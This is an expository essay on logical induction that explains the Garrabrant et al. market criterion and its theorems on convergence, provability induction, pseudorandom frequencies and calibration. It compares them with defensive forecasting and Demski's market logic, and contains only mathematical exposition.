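In defensive forecasting, the actual outcome settles every bet at the end of the round, whereas LIA has to value holdings across all the worlds not yet ruled out.

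The opponents differ too. Vovk and colleagues give Skeptic strategies designed to detect particular faults in the forecasts, and the quality of the forecasts depends heavily on which faults those are. If Skeptic only checks whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average, Forecaster can defend itself by forecasting 1 when past outcomes have exceeded past forecasts and 0 when they have fallen short. The total error then never exceeds 1, but the forecasts are useless. They become sensible once Skeptic also bets on errors near particular probabilities. On 1,000 simulated coin flips, a simplified version of this method gave almost the same probabilities as Laplace's classical rule, which estimates the chance of a 1 from the share of 1s so far. With LIA, nobody has to pick the right tests, because it faces every efficiently computable trader.

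Some of Skeptic's strategies also handle wealth differently from LIA. In the basic one, Skeptic bets a fixed fraction ε of its current capital, so its stake in round n is $\varepsilon \mathcal{K}_{n-1}$. If Skeptic divides its money between two such accounts, one for betting on 1 and the other for betting on 0, it bets more from the account that has won more, and that account has more influence on the next forecast. LIA's weights are fixed, so they don't shift influence toward past winners in this way.

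Skeptic's strategies don't have to be continuous if Forecaster may randomise. Forecaster announces a probability distribution over forecasts and then draws one from it, so if Skeptic's strategy switches from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, Skeptic can't be sure which side of 50 cents the forecast will land on. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives this variant from the continuous one by smoothing out the jumps in Skeptic's moves.

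### A version built on reflective oracles

A reconstruction called *bounded oracle induction* also relies on randomness. It uses a *bounded reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs have limited running time and may consult the oracle themselves. A program could therefore ask the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite, but this causes no contradiction because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's, implies that such oracles exist.

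In this version the traders state conditions. Each day the algorithm picks a program and a budget at random, favouring simple programs and small budgets, and asks the program for a claim B about the world. It then samples a world from *its own* probability distribution, conditional on B. If the program has exceeded its budget or broken the rules, the algorithm samples from its distribution without any condition. The distribution is thus a mixture of conditional versions of itself. This definition looks circular, but the oracle makes it workable. (The algorithm also mixes in a small share of uniformly random worlds, which shrinks every day.)

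Naming a condition is equivalent to betting on it. When the market gives B a probability of 25%, a trader that puts its dollar on B gets 4 dollars back if B is true and nothing otherwise, the same as if it had bought four shares of B at 25 cents each. Most of the traders in the 2016 proofs can also be rewritten as traders that name conditions, because they never risk more than 1 dollar a day.

In this version, the prices come from a single probability distribution over worlds every day, whereas LIA's prices for related sentences can contradict each other at any finite time. However, this version needs an oracle that can tell whether any formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method. No trader within the time limit can exploit the market, but the proofs of two of LIA's properties don't apply to this version because they use traders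 that don't fit the 1-dollar limit. These properties concern probabilities conditional on new axioms and the absence of bias when feedback arrives regularly. It remains a conjecture that traders within the limit can replace the ones used in those proofs.

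## How resisting exploitation teaches provable patterns

The criterion only forbids certain profits, but this is enough to make a reasoner learn patterns. Suppose a program can find a regularity among sentences in polynomial time, such as a rule for writing down theorems of a certain form. If prices never came to reflect the regularity, a trader running this program could keep buying underpriced sentences and selling overpriced ones. Its profits would grow without limit while its risk stayed bounded, which the criterion rules out, so prices must come to reflect the regularity. Garrabrant and colleagues offer this argument as an intuitive case for the whole theory, then prove a version of it for one kind of regularity after another.

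The argument doesn't depend on how the reasoner works. To show that a market is not a logical inductor, you only have to describe one efficient trader that exploits it. The argument also applies to patterns nobody has noticed yet, because every efficient betting program counts as a trader, whether or not anyone has written it.

Besides finding a wrong price, a trader has to be able to collect its profit, either because the deductive process settles the sentence or because the price moves and the trader can resell. It also has to limit how much it has at stake while it waits. Most of the work in the proofs is in meeting these two conditions.

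### Prices that settle

The simplest result is that the price of every sentence converges, so that the limit

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$$

always exists. If a price never settles, there must be two levels that it keeps crossing forever. Say the price of φ falls below 40 cents infinitely often and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy a share each time the price is below 40 cents and sell it the next time the price is above 60. It makes at least 20 cents on every swing, so it exploits the market.

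This trader breaks the continuity rule because it switches abruptly at 40 and 60 cents. A trader that simply buys at low prices and sells at high ones could also take on too much risk. It might buy 10 shares over several days before it can sell them, then 100, then 1,000. Every batch makes a profit, but the possible loss on the current batch keeps growing, so the trader's plausible net worth has no lower bound and the trader does not count as exploiting the market.

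The actual proof solves both problems by phasing trades in gradually and never holding more than one share. If H is the number of shares the trader already holds, its trade on day n is

$$T_n[\phi] = (1-H)\cdot \text{Low}(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)) - H\cdot \text{High}(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)).$$

With our numbers, "Low" rises steadily from 0 at a price of 45 cents to 1 at 40 cents and stays at 1 below that. "High" rises from 0 at 55 cents to 1 at 60 cents and stays at 1 above that. One swing of the price might go like this:

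| Price of φ | Trade | Shares held | Cash so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 cents | buys 0.6 | 0.6 | −25.2 cents |
| 39 cents | buys 0.4 | 1 | −40.8 cents |
| 58 cents | sells 0.6 | 0.4 | −6.0 cents |
| 61 cents | sells 0.4 | 0 | +18.4 cents |

The trader can never be down by more than 45 cents, and each complete swing earns it at least 10.

All of this profit comes from reselling, so it doesn't matter whether φ is true or whether the deductive process ever proves or refutes it. Even a sentence that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute must end up with a stable price. But convergence doesn't constrain what that price is, so this theorem alone would allow the price of "1+1=2" to settle at 50 cents.

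### Coherence in the limit

The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. Gaifman had shown that prices obey these laws if they meet the three conditions in his definition of coherence, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that would exploit any violation of those conditions.

For the first two conditions, we need only the kind of trader that bought "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day. If the price of a theorem settles at 90 cents, such a trader gains about 10 cents a day once the theorem is proved. If the price of a refutable sentence settles at 10 cents, a trader can make the same profit by selling it.

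The third condition concerns sentences that exclude each other. Suppose φ and ψ are such a pair, and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "φ or ψ" settles at 60 instead of 70. Once the process has ruled out the worlds where both are true, a trader buys "φ or ψ" for 60 cents and sells φ and ψ for 70 cents in total. If either sentence is true, the trader collects a dollar on the share it bought and owes a dollar on one of the shares it sold. If neither is true, no share pays anything. Either way, the trader keeps 10 cents, and it can repeat the trade the next day. If "φ or ψ" costs more than 70 cents, the reverse trade makes money.

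These traders have to start after the relevant fact has been revealed and the prices have nearly settled. They don't need to work out which day that is, because for every possible starting day there is a trader with that day written into its program, and the proof only needs one of them to exploit the market.

The limiting prices therefore form a probability distribution over the consistent completions of the theory, each of which decides every sentence. For instance, if φ provably implies ψ, then the limiting price of ψ is at least as high as that of φ, even if the theory decides neither.

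Coherence in the limit is not very impressive by itself, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. A program that prices every sentence at 0, and raises the price to 1 when it finds a proof, also ends up giving 1 to exactly the provable sentences. Abram Demski had already published an algorithm in 2012 whose probabilities become fully coherent in the limit. Useful reasoning has to get things right before a proof is found, but a reasoner can be coherent in the limit and still behave absurdly for arbitrarily long. For example, if prg is a slow program, the reasoner could be certain both that prg(7)=0 and that prg(7)=1 until someone finishes running prg on 7.

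### Believing theorems before anyone proves them

The main result of this kind is *provability induction*. If an efficient program writes out a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and every one of them is a theorem, then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \to 1.$$

The program has to write the sentences quickly, but proving them may take any amount of time. Likewise, if every sentence in the sequence is refutable, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.

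Suppose prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this as a general law. Let φₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is a theorem, because running prg on input n proves it. The running time might grow so fast that the deductive process proves φ₁ on day 1, φ₂ on day 10, φ₃ on day 100, and so on. Even so, once n is large enough, the reasoner is confident in φₙ by day n, long before the deductive process proves it.

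To see why, suppose the price of φₙ on day n is below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader waits for such a day, buys one share, and holds it until the process proves the sentence. The share is then worth a dollar in every remaining world, so the trader has made more than 10 cents and moves on to the next sentence priced below 90 cents. Because it can repeat this forever and never has more than one share at stake, it exploits the market.

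The profits can come very slowly. If the price of φₙ on day n is always 85 cents, the trader might buy φ₂ on day 2 and make a 15-cent profit on day 10. It then buys φ₁₁ on day 11 and waits until day 10 billion. It buys again the next day, and that bet pays off on a day whose number has about 10 billion digits. More aggressive traders could profit sooner, but the proof doesn't need them. The criterion doesn't discount late profits, so the trader's total still grows without limit, however long the proofs are. This is why a logical inductor can learn to believe sentences arbitrarily long before they are proved. If the definition of exploitation discounted later profits at a fixed daily rate, this trader's total could stay small forever, and the argument would fail.

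The trader also has to notice when its last bet has settled, which can be hard to do in polynomial time. To check whether the sentences released so far imply φₙ, it may have to search through an enormous number of truth assignments. The full proof gets around this by giving the trader a quick and cautious test. On day n, the trader runs the check on each list released so far, but for at most n steps, and it treats a bet as open until one of these checks succeeds. It may go on treating a bet as open long after the proof has come out, but it always finds out in the end. (Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general theorem about pseudorandom sequences in this way, and provability induction is the special case in which all the sentences are true.)

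Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, and the program that writes the sentences to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was known for producing correct results without rigorous proofs. Hardy proves as many of Ramanujan's claims as he can. After enough of them turn out to be right, he starts to believe new ones even though their proofs are far beyond him. Similarly, traders in LIA that bet against φₙ lose money each time the process finishes running prg on another input. Because their budgets are limited, those that keep betting against the pattern eventually have to stop.

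The comparison is a little generous to the theorem, because Hardy's trust could survive an occasional mistake. Provability induction applies only if every sentence is a theorem. (A finite number of exceptions at the start does no harm, because the sequence that begins after the last exception still qualifies.)

The reasoner also doesn't have to believe the general law. Peano arithmetic can't prove that prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and another theorem shows that the limiting price of any unprovable sentence is below 1. A logical inductor will therefore become almost certain that each output in turn is 0, 1 or 2, while its price for the claim about all outputs converges to a value below 1.

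### Why it is enough to check day n

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on to a sequence *in a timely manner* if, for every margin ε above 0, there is a day N such that

$$|\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) - p_n| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n > N.$$

The definition sets no limit on how large N can be. Checking the nth sentence on day n is also somewhat arbitrary, since a good reasoner might be expected to believe it sooner. The reasoner can do so because provability induction also applies to sequences that skip ahead. If an efficient program can write out φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, another can write out φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on. From some point on, the reasoner therefore believes each square-numbered sentence by the day equal to the square root of its number. If φ₁₀₀ is past that point, the reasoner believes it by day 10.

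The reasoner can skip much further with claims about programs. The Ackermann function Ack(n,n) grows so fast that nobody could write out its values in digits even for small n. But the sentence "prg(Ack(n,n)) is 0, 1 or 2" is short, because it only has to include the function's definition. An efficient program can list these sentences, and each is provable in principle, so the reasoner also learns to believe them in a timely manner. Each of these sequences has its own N, and there is no single day by which the reasoner has learned them all.

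Provability induction leaves open what happens after day n. The price of φₙ could be 99 cents on day n, drop to 40 cents a week later, and recover only when the proof arrives. A theorem called *persistence of knowledge* rules this out for large n. If the limiting prices of the sentences follow an efficiently computable pattern p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, then

$$\sup_{m \ge n} |\mathbb{P}_m(\phi_n) - p_n| \to 0.$$

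The left side is the largest error in the price of φₙ on day n or any later day. Roughly, this error must shrink because, if the price dipped by a fixed amount infinitely often, a trader could keep buying φₙ during the dips and selling it after the price recovered.

The theorem still allows prices to be very wrong on isolated days. If you set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because changing prices on a finite number of days never lets a trader make unlimited money. Persistence still holds because it concerns the price of the nth sentence from day n onward, and that period includes day 23 only for the first 23 sentences.

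Both theorems require the final probabilities to follow a pattern that an efficient program can compute. Suppose instead that φₙ is "digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7". The final price of each of these sentences is 0 or 1, but presumably no efficient program can predict which. *Preemptive learning* covers such cases with a pair of equations. Let $a_n$ be the highest price that φₙ reaches or approaches from day n onward, and let $b_n$ be the lowest. Then

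$$\liminf \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) = \liminf a_n, \qquad \limsup \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) = \limsup b_n,$$

where "lim inf" is the lowest level that a sequence keeps coming back to as n grows, and "lim sup" is the highest.

According to the first equation, if every φₙ reaches a price of at least p on day n or later, then for large n its price is already at least about p on day n. Otherwise a trader could buy φₙ on day n and resell it when its price reached p. The second equation gives the corresponding result for upper limits.

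Suppose that each claim about π will at some point spend a long time at 10% before the process settles it. Each claim's price is then at least 10% at some time, so its price on day n can't stay noticeably below 10%. Its price is also at most 10% at some time, so its price on day n can't stay noticeably above 10% either, and must therefore approach 10%. Preemptive learning shows only that if the reasoner is ever going to adopt this pattern, it will do so by day n. It doesn't show that 10% is the right figure or that the reasoner will ever arrive at it.

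### Relationships between sentences

Provability induction implies that the reasoner will come to believe "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", but it implies little about the separate claims "prg(n)=0", "prg(n)=1" and "prg(n)=2". Each is true for some inputs and false for others, so none of them gives a sequence of theorems.

The theorem on *exclusive and exhaustive relationships* constrains the prices of these claims as a group. If the theory proves, for every n, that exactly one of k sentences is true, then the sum of their prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Suppose the three claims about prg(n) are priced at 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of 1.20 dollars. It will owe exactly 1 dollar whatever prg(n) turns out to be, so it makes 20 cents. If the prices add up to less than a dollar, the trader buys one share of each instead.

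For a fixed set of sentences, coherence in the limit already implied that the prices would eventually add up to 1. Under the new theorem, they must do so on day n, while the output is still unknown. A logical inductor therefore can't keep making the mistake of the reasoner that was certain of both prg(7)=0 and prg(7)=1 on input after input. It can still make that mistake about prg(7), or about any finite number of inputs.

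Garrabrant and colleagues extend the result to any linear inequality between the truth values of sentences, if the coefficients stay within a fixed bound and an efficient program can list the inequalities. For example, suppose prg(n) is 0 whenever a second program, helper, returns an error on input n. On day n, the price of "prg(n)=0" must then be at least about as high as the price of "helper(n) returns an error".

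In another example from the paper, exactly three sentences out of every group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The reasoner learns to keep the seven prices adding up to about 3, even though one price may fall to zero when the process refutes that sentence and another may rise because a likely sentence implies it. This gives some idea of how beliefs can be reasonable before the answers are known, since the prices reflect how many sentences in each group are true even while the reasoner can't tell which ones.

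### How much of the coherence is learned

The trader who sold three shares for 1.20 dollars made money partly because the criterion values shares only in worlds that obey the classical rules for "and", "or" and "not". No logical inductor could learn different rules. The reasoner has to learn which sentences are theorems and which exclude each other, but not what those facts imply for the prices.

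Suppose we changed the rule for settling bets. A share now pays a dollar when the process releases its sentence and becomes worthless when the process releases the negation. Until then, it could be worth anything from 0 to 1 dollar, regardless of what other shares are worth. Provability induction would still hold, because its trader buys shares only in sentences that the process will eventually release. The prices of the three claims about prg(n) would still have to add up to about 1, because the process will eventually establish one of them and refute the other two.

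The change matters for sentences that the process never settles. Suppose Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute φ, and shares in φ and "not φ" cost 10 cents each. Under the original rule, one of the two is true in every world, so a trader that buys both gains 80 cents at once and can do it again every day. Under the new rule, neither share ever pays. The trader's possible losses grow by 20 cents a day, so it can't exploit the prices this way, even though they add up to only 20 cents.

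*Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* similarly observes that logical induction would be a prediction market about what Peano arithmetic proves if it paid out only on proofs. Logical induction also assigns meaningful prices to undecidable sentences, but only because of how it uses propositionally consistent worlds.

I think this weakens one argument for the theory, that coherence follows from inexploitability, because much of the coherence for undecidable sentences comes from the rule for valuing shares. The results about learning theorems ahead of their proofs don't have this weakness.

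Demski has explored what logic a market would produce without a classical rule for settling bets. In *Market Logic II*, he considers goods that can have any value from 0 to 1 dollar and need never settle at either end. A market maker agrees to any exchange that carries no risk for it. If it would always hand over G in exchange for H, because H can never be worth less, then G implies H. The logical connectives are contracts whose payoffs depend on the values of other goods. "Not G" is a bet against G with a full dollar set aside to cover it, so it is worth 1 dollar minus the value of G. There turn out to be two natural versions of "or" and two of "and":

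| Contract | Payoff | Value if G is worth 60 cents | Value if G is worth 1 dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| not G | 1 dollar minus G | 40 cents | 0 |
| G or not G, first version | the more valuable of the two | 60 cents | 1 dollar |
| G or not G, second version | their sum, up to 1 dollar | 1 dollar | 1 dollar |
| G and not G, first version | the less valuable of the two | 40 cents | 0 |
| G and not G, second version | their sum minus 1 dollar, but at least 0 | 0 | 0 |

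The last column is ordinary classical logic. In the column before it, "G or not G" is no longer certain under the first version of "or". The second version makes it certain again but, oddly, also makes "G or G" worth a full dollar when G is worth only 60 cents. "Not not G" always has the same value as G. In the sequel, *Market Truth*, Demski identifies the result as Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between true and false.

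Demski concludes that Dutch book arguments are often "rigged" in favor of their conclusions. In his example, a bookie can force the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1 only if the bet is certain to resolve. An intuitionist doesn't accept that every statement is either true or false, and so has no reason to grant that the bet will resolve.

This law still holds in Demski's own market, however, because "not G" is defined to pay 1 dollar minus G. The two values therefore always add up to a dollar, even if nothing ever resolves. Demski has replaced one built-in rule with another, and he acknowledges that limiting values to the range from 0 to 1 is also an assumption he brought in from outside. The posts are a sketch, and he has not proved that these connectives are enough to build every contract he has in mind. He also expects his argument to do little to persuade people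 who think every meaningful statement is true or false. For someone who holds this view about arithmetic, valuing shares in classical worlds is a reasonable way to set up the problem.

*Market Truth* also suggests a way to get classical logic back for arithmetic. One trader has infinitely more money than all the others and uses it to enforce classical logic and the theorems of Peano arithmetic on the goods that represent arithmetical sentences. Other goods can still have intermediate values. But Demski uses infinite wealth to model evidence that fixes prices from outside, so classical logic still doesn't emerge from the market itself. He leaves open when some goods would come to follow classical logic without such help.

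*Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* changes the settlement rule in another way, so that shares no longer depend on a formal theory. Imagine an infinite grid of black and white squares, and a bet that some row is entirely black. No finite inspection can settle the bet, and checking larger and larger patches can reward a false bet. Suppose you look at a larger square patch each day and pay the holder a dollar if some row is black across the patch. The holder returns the dollar if the next patch has no such row. If row 1 turns white after one square, row 2 after two squares, and so on, every patch contains such a row. The holder therefore always has the dollar, even though no row of the grid is entirely black.

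The post solves this by making the two sides of the bet play a game. The holder names a row, the opponent names a column, and the holder wins if that square is black. For more complicated sentences, the holder makes the choice for each "there exists" and the opponent makes the choice for each "for every". The post's main theorem is that a sentence's price approaches 1 dollar if some program can always win as its holder. For example, a program can always win as the holder of "There are infinitely many primes" because, whatever number the opponent names, it can search for a larger prime.

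Other sentences are easy to prove but hard to win with. One example is the claim that for every program there is a number of steps within which it halts, if it ever halts. This is trivially true in classical logic, so a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic would come to price it at 1 dollar. In the game, the opponent names a program and the holder has to name the number of steps. A program that always did this correctly would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists, and the theorem doesn't apply. The post has no result about the prices of such sentences. It also has no equivalent of provability induction, because its theorems describe only where prices end up, not whether they get there before the bets are settled.

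## How resisting exploitation teaches frequencies and calibration

Provability induction doesn't cover sequences in which some sentences are true, some are false, and no fast program can tell which. The claims "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7" are probably an example. Preemptive learning left open whether a logical inductor would ever settle on a probability of 10% for them, and it isn't obvious why 10% would be right when nothing about π is random.

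*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) turned this into a test. It uses a sequence of powers of 3 that starts with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of more than 7 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and probably no one will ever learn its first digit. About 30.1% of ordinary powers of 3 begin with a 1. A program passes the *Benford test* if the probabilities it quickly assigns to "the nth number in this sequence begins with a 1" approach 30.1% as n grows.

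For 30.1% to be the best guess, the share of these numbers that begin with a 1 must tend to 30.1%, and there must be no quick way to pick out some that begin with a 1 more or less often than the rest. If nearly all the even-numbered terms began with a 1, 30.1% would be a bad guess for those terms, whatever the overall share. Nobody has proved either condition, so Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues assume both. A program could pass this one test by having 0.301 written into it, so they ask for a program that finds the right frequency in every sequence of this kind.

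### Random relative to a reasoner

A *divergent weighting* picks out part of a sequence of sentences by giving the nth sentence a weight $w_n$ between 0 and 1, where the weights add up to infinity. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting selects an infinite subsequence, such as the even-numbered sentences. A weight strictly between 0 and 1 includes a sentence partially.

A weighting is *generable* from the market if an efficient program can output, for each n, a formula that gives $w_n$ as a continuous function of the prices up to day n. For example, the weight could rise from 0 to 1 as the price of φₙ goes from 50 to 51 cents. This weighting picks out the sentences that the reasoner considers more likely true than false.

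Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of decidable sentences *pseudorandom* with frequency p, relative to the market, if every generable divergent weighting satisfies

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\text{Thm}(\phi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} = p,$$

where Thm(φᵢ) is 1 if the theory proves φᵢ and 0 if it refutes it. In other words, no efficient method can select sentences that are true more or less often than the others, even with the help of the market's prices. This help can be substantial, because a market may take far longer than polynomial time to compute its prices. (If coin tosses decided the sentences, each with probability p of "true", the sequence would almost surely be pseudorandom with frequency p.)

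The theorem on *pseudorandom frequencies* is that if an efficient program can write out such a sequence, then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \to p.$$

If the Ackermann digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, with 7s making up a tenth of them, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. Each claim's price still ends up at $0 or $1, but only after the reasoner has had time to compute the digit.

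Nobody has proved that the digits of π at Ackermann positions can't be efficiently predicted, or even that a tenth of all the digits of π are 7s. If some fast program could predict the digits at those positions, 10% would be the wrong probability for a 7, and provability induction would make the reasoner's prices follow the program's predictions instead.

The 2015 paper gave an algorithm that passes its general test. It left open whether any program could pass the test and also have its probabilities for undecidable sentences converge to coherent values. Logical inductors have coherent limits and also learn the right frequencies for pseudorandom sequences, though LIA has no running-time bound comparable to the older algorithm's.

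### How a trader profits from unpredictable claims

Suppose 10% is the right frequency, but the price of the nth claim on day n drops below 6 cents infinitely often. A trader can start buying when the price is below 8 cents and buy at full size below 6 cents. As in the proof of provability induction, its holdings in claims it can't yet confirm as settled never total more than one share.

The trader has no information about which claims are true, but the number of shares it buys each day is a weighting generable from the market. The weighting is also divergent, because every claim is eventually settled, after which the trader can buy again the next time the price is low. By the definition of pseudorandomness, a tenth of the trader's shares must therefore pay out in the long run.

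Once that proportion stays above 9%, the trader pays at most 8 cents for a share and gets back at least 9 cents on average. After it has bought N shares, its net worth in every world still in play is at least

$$0.01\,N - 1 \text{ dollars},$$

where the 1 dollar allows for the share that may still be unsettled. By the thousandth share it is at least 9 dollars ahead, and its profit keeps growing, so it exploits the market. If the price is too high infinitely often, a trader that sells does the same.

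The definition has to include weightings that depend on prices because the trader would lose money if 7s were rarer exactly when their price was low, even if 7s made up a tenth of the digits overall.

Suppose a quick check shows that 80% of the odd-numbered claims in a sequence and 20% of the even-numbered ones are true, and no efficient method can improve on this. The reasoner then learns to assign probabilities that alternate between 80% and 20%. This follows from a more general theorem, which lets the frequency p vary from day to day, and even with the market's prices.

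### Calibration and bias

The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies starts from a pattern and shows that the reasoner learns it. *Recurring calibration* starts from the reasoner's prices and asks whether they match the facts. Take any sequence of decidable sentences that an efficient program can write out, and a price range from a to b. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the price of φᵢ on day i is well inside the range and 0 if it is outside, with a continuous slope at each edge. If these weights add up to infinity, consider the frequency of truth among the sentences they pick out:

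$$F_n = \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\text{Thm}(\phi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}.$$

If $F_n$ converges, its limit lies between a and b. If it doesn't converge, it still has a *limit point* between a and b, meaning it keeps returning arbitrarily close to some number in that range. So if the reasoner prices infinitely many claims at 79 to 81 cents, and the fraction of those claims that are true converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%.

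A forecaster can easily fake calibration. Suppose it has assigned a probability of 80% to each of 100 claims, and only 70 were true. If it then assigns 80% to 50 more claims that it knows to be true, 120 of the 150 claims will be true, which is 80%.

*Recurring unbiasedness* makes this harder to get away with, because it applies to every generable divergent weighting, and not only to those that pick out a price range. The average bias under a weighting is

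$$B_n = \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i) - \text{Thm}(\phi_i)\big)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i},$$

and the theorem is that 0 is a limit point of $B_n$. If $B_n$ converges, it converges to 0. A reasoner that kept padding its record with known truths at 80% would have a steady bias of −20 points on those claims, so if an efficient program could pick them out, the reasoner would violate the theorem.

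To prove this, suppose that from some day on the bias stays below −2ε, so the reasoner's prices are too low on average. A trader that starts on day k and buys in proportion to the weights might not profit, because much of the bias may come from the days it missed. It therefore buys only ε/(1+k) of a share per unit of weight, so the missed days can cost it at most ε. This leaves it a profit of at least ε on trades of a fixed total size. Such a trader exists for every large enough k, so a single trader can combine them and exploit the market.

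The bias therefore can't stay below zero by a fixed margin forever, and by the same argument it can't stay above zero by a fixed margin either. If it keeps moving from one side to the other, it must pass close to zero each time, because new sentences change the average less and less.

The argument doesn't limit how far the bias strays in between. Its traders are sure to profit only if the bias never reverses, so the argument can't rule out a bias that keeps changing direction.

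### Clusters

Garrabrant and colleagues show with an example that such swings can happen to a reasoner whose probabilities are exactly right. The first sentence in their sequence claims that digit number Ack(1,1) of π is even. The next 10 sentences all claim that digit number Ack(2,2) is even, the next 100 make the same claim about digit number Ack(3,3), and so on. If nobody can predict these digits, the right probability for a late sentence is 50%. But the sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false, and each cluster is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones combined.

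The same difficulty arises with coins, as Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, had shown. A forecaster predicts one fair coin once, a second coin 10 times, a third 100 times, and so on, and makes all its predictions about a coin before seeing how it landed. The penalty for each prediction is the squared error. Here is one possible run, with a forecaster that always gives heads 50% and a "gambler" that always gives heads 100%:

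| Coin | Predictions | Result | Heads so far | Total penalty at 50% | Total penalty of the gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | heads | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | tails | 9% | 2.75 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | heads | 91% | 28 | 10 |
| 4 | 1,000 | tails | 9% | 278 | 1,010 |
| 5 | 10,000 | tails | 1% | 2,778 | 11,010 |
| 6 | 100,000 | heads | 90% | 27,778 | 11,010 |

The 50% forecaster makes the best possible predictions, but its record looks badly calibrated at the end of every coin. During coin 6, the share of heads is within five points of 50% for only about 4,450 of the 100,000 predictions, and during coin 5 it is never that close.

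The gambler looks far better than the 50% forecaster after coin 6, although it was only lucky. A forecaster's regret is its total penalty minus that of the best rival. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that if the rivals include this gambler and one that always bets on tails, no forecaster's average regret goes to zero. Giving later predictions less weight, so that each coin counts equally, is not enough, because the coins could then come in even longer runs. Choosing the weights to suit each case would amount to building in the answer.

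One solution is to compare forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that the result of each arrives before the next is made. A gambler then gets only one bet per coin, so it can't stay lucky indefinitely.

Logical induction uses a similar idea to handle the clusters. Let f be a function that assigns each day n a later day f(n), and that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). A weighting is *f-patient* if there is a constant C such that

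$$\sum_{i=n}^{f(n)} w_i \le C \quad \text{for every } n.$$

If f(n) allows enough time to compute the digit that determines whether the nth sentence is true, a patient weighting can put a total weight of at most C on a cluster, however many sentences it contains. The weighted frequency of true sentences can then converge to 50% even though the ordinary frequency never converges.

The general theorem on varying frequencies only requires the sequence to look random to patient weightings, for some choice of f. The trader in its proof is also patient, because it holds at most one share in total in bets that may be unsettled or whose waiting time isn't over. So if the parities of the Ackermann digits are in fact hard to predict, the day-n price of the nth sentence in the clusters approaches 50 cents as n grows. The logical inductor gets these probabilities right, even though its calibration record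 would look bad on most days.

### Unbiasedness from feedback

For the bias to vanish, and not just return to zero now and then, the reasoner needs to be able to find out how its earlier predictions turned out. *Unbiasedness from feedback* specifies how soon. Suppose a weighting puts weight only on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. Suppose also that a program can work out whether the sentence for day f(n) is true in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n+1), the number of the next day on the list. Then

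$$B_n \to 0.$$

If a fast program could compute the answer, provability induction ensures that the price is close to the truth by day f(n+1), even if the deductive process hasn't released the answer by then.

The proof uses a trader that takes advantage of this. On each chosen day, it buys shares in that day's sentence, and it sells them on the next chosen day, when their price is close to 0 or 1 dollar. It starts with 1 dollar and buys in proportion to its current wealth, like a gambler using the Kelly strategy. If it buys a tenth of a share for each dollar it has, and every share costs 50 cents, its wealth grows by 5% when the sentence is true and shrinks by 5% when it is false.

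If 80 of the first 100 sentences turn out to be true, the trader has about $17.80. If only 50 are true, it has 88 cents. It can never lose more than its original dollar, however long a losing streak lasts.

This trader can exploit a bias that swings up and down. Its wealth after each bet reflects the average bias so far, so it is rich whenever that average is well below zero, even if it was nearly broke between those times. If the average dropped that low infinitely often, the trader's wealth would reach higher and higher peaks as the total weight grew, and it would exploit the market. A trader that bets on every sentence in a cluster can't do this, because it has to place its bets long before it learns how any of them turned out.

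The theorem still applies to a sparse selection from the clusters. We can pick one sentence, wait until there has been time to compute its digit, then pick a sentence from a later cluster, and so on. The reasoner's average bias on these sentences does go to zero. The waits soon become extremely long, since Ack(4,4) already has far too many digits to write out.

### Calibration in online learning

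Online learning studies forecasters that predict a series of outcomes, usually seeing each result before making the next prediction. This is the best possible feedback, and it lets a forecaster achieve calibration without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise. Vovk traces randomised forecasting to Foster and Vohra, whose results, like those for logical inductors, hold only in the limit. Later authors found versions that apply after a finite number of rounds.

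Logical inductors don't need to randomise, because the weights in recurring calibration slope down to zero at the edges of the price range being tested. Suppose the outcome is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 50%. If a forecaster always announces 49.99%, the outcome is always 1, so the forecaster looks badly calibrated under a test that counts all forecasts below 50% equally. A sloped test gives that forecast almost no weight.

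*Predictions as statements and decisions* has a similar result for defensive forecasting. A single forecasting strategy can pass, in the limit, every test that depends continuously on the circumstances, the forecast and the outcome.

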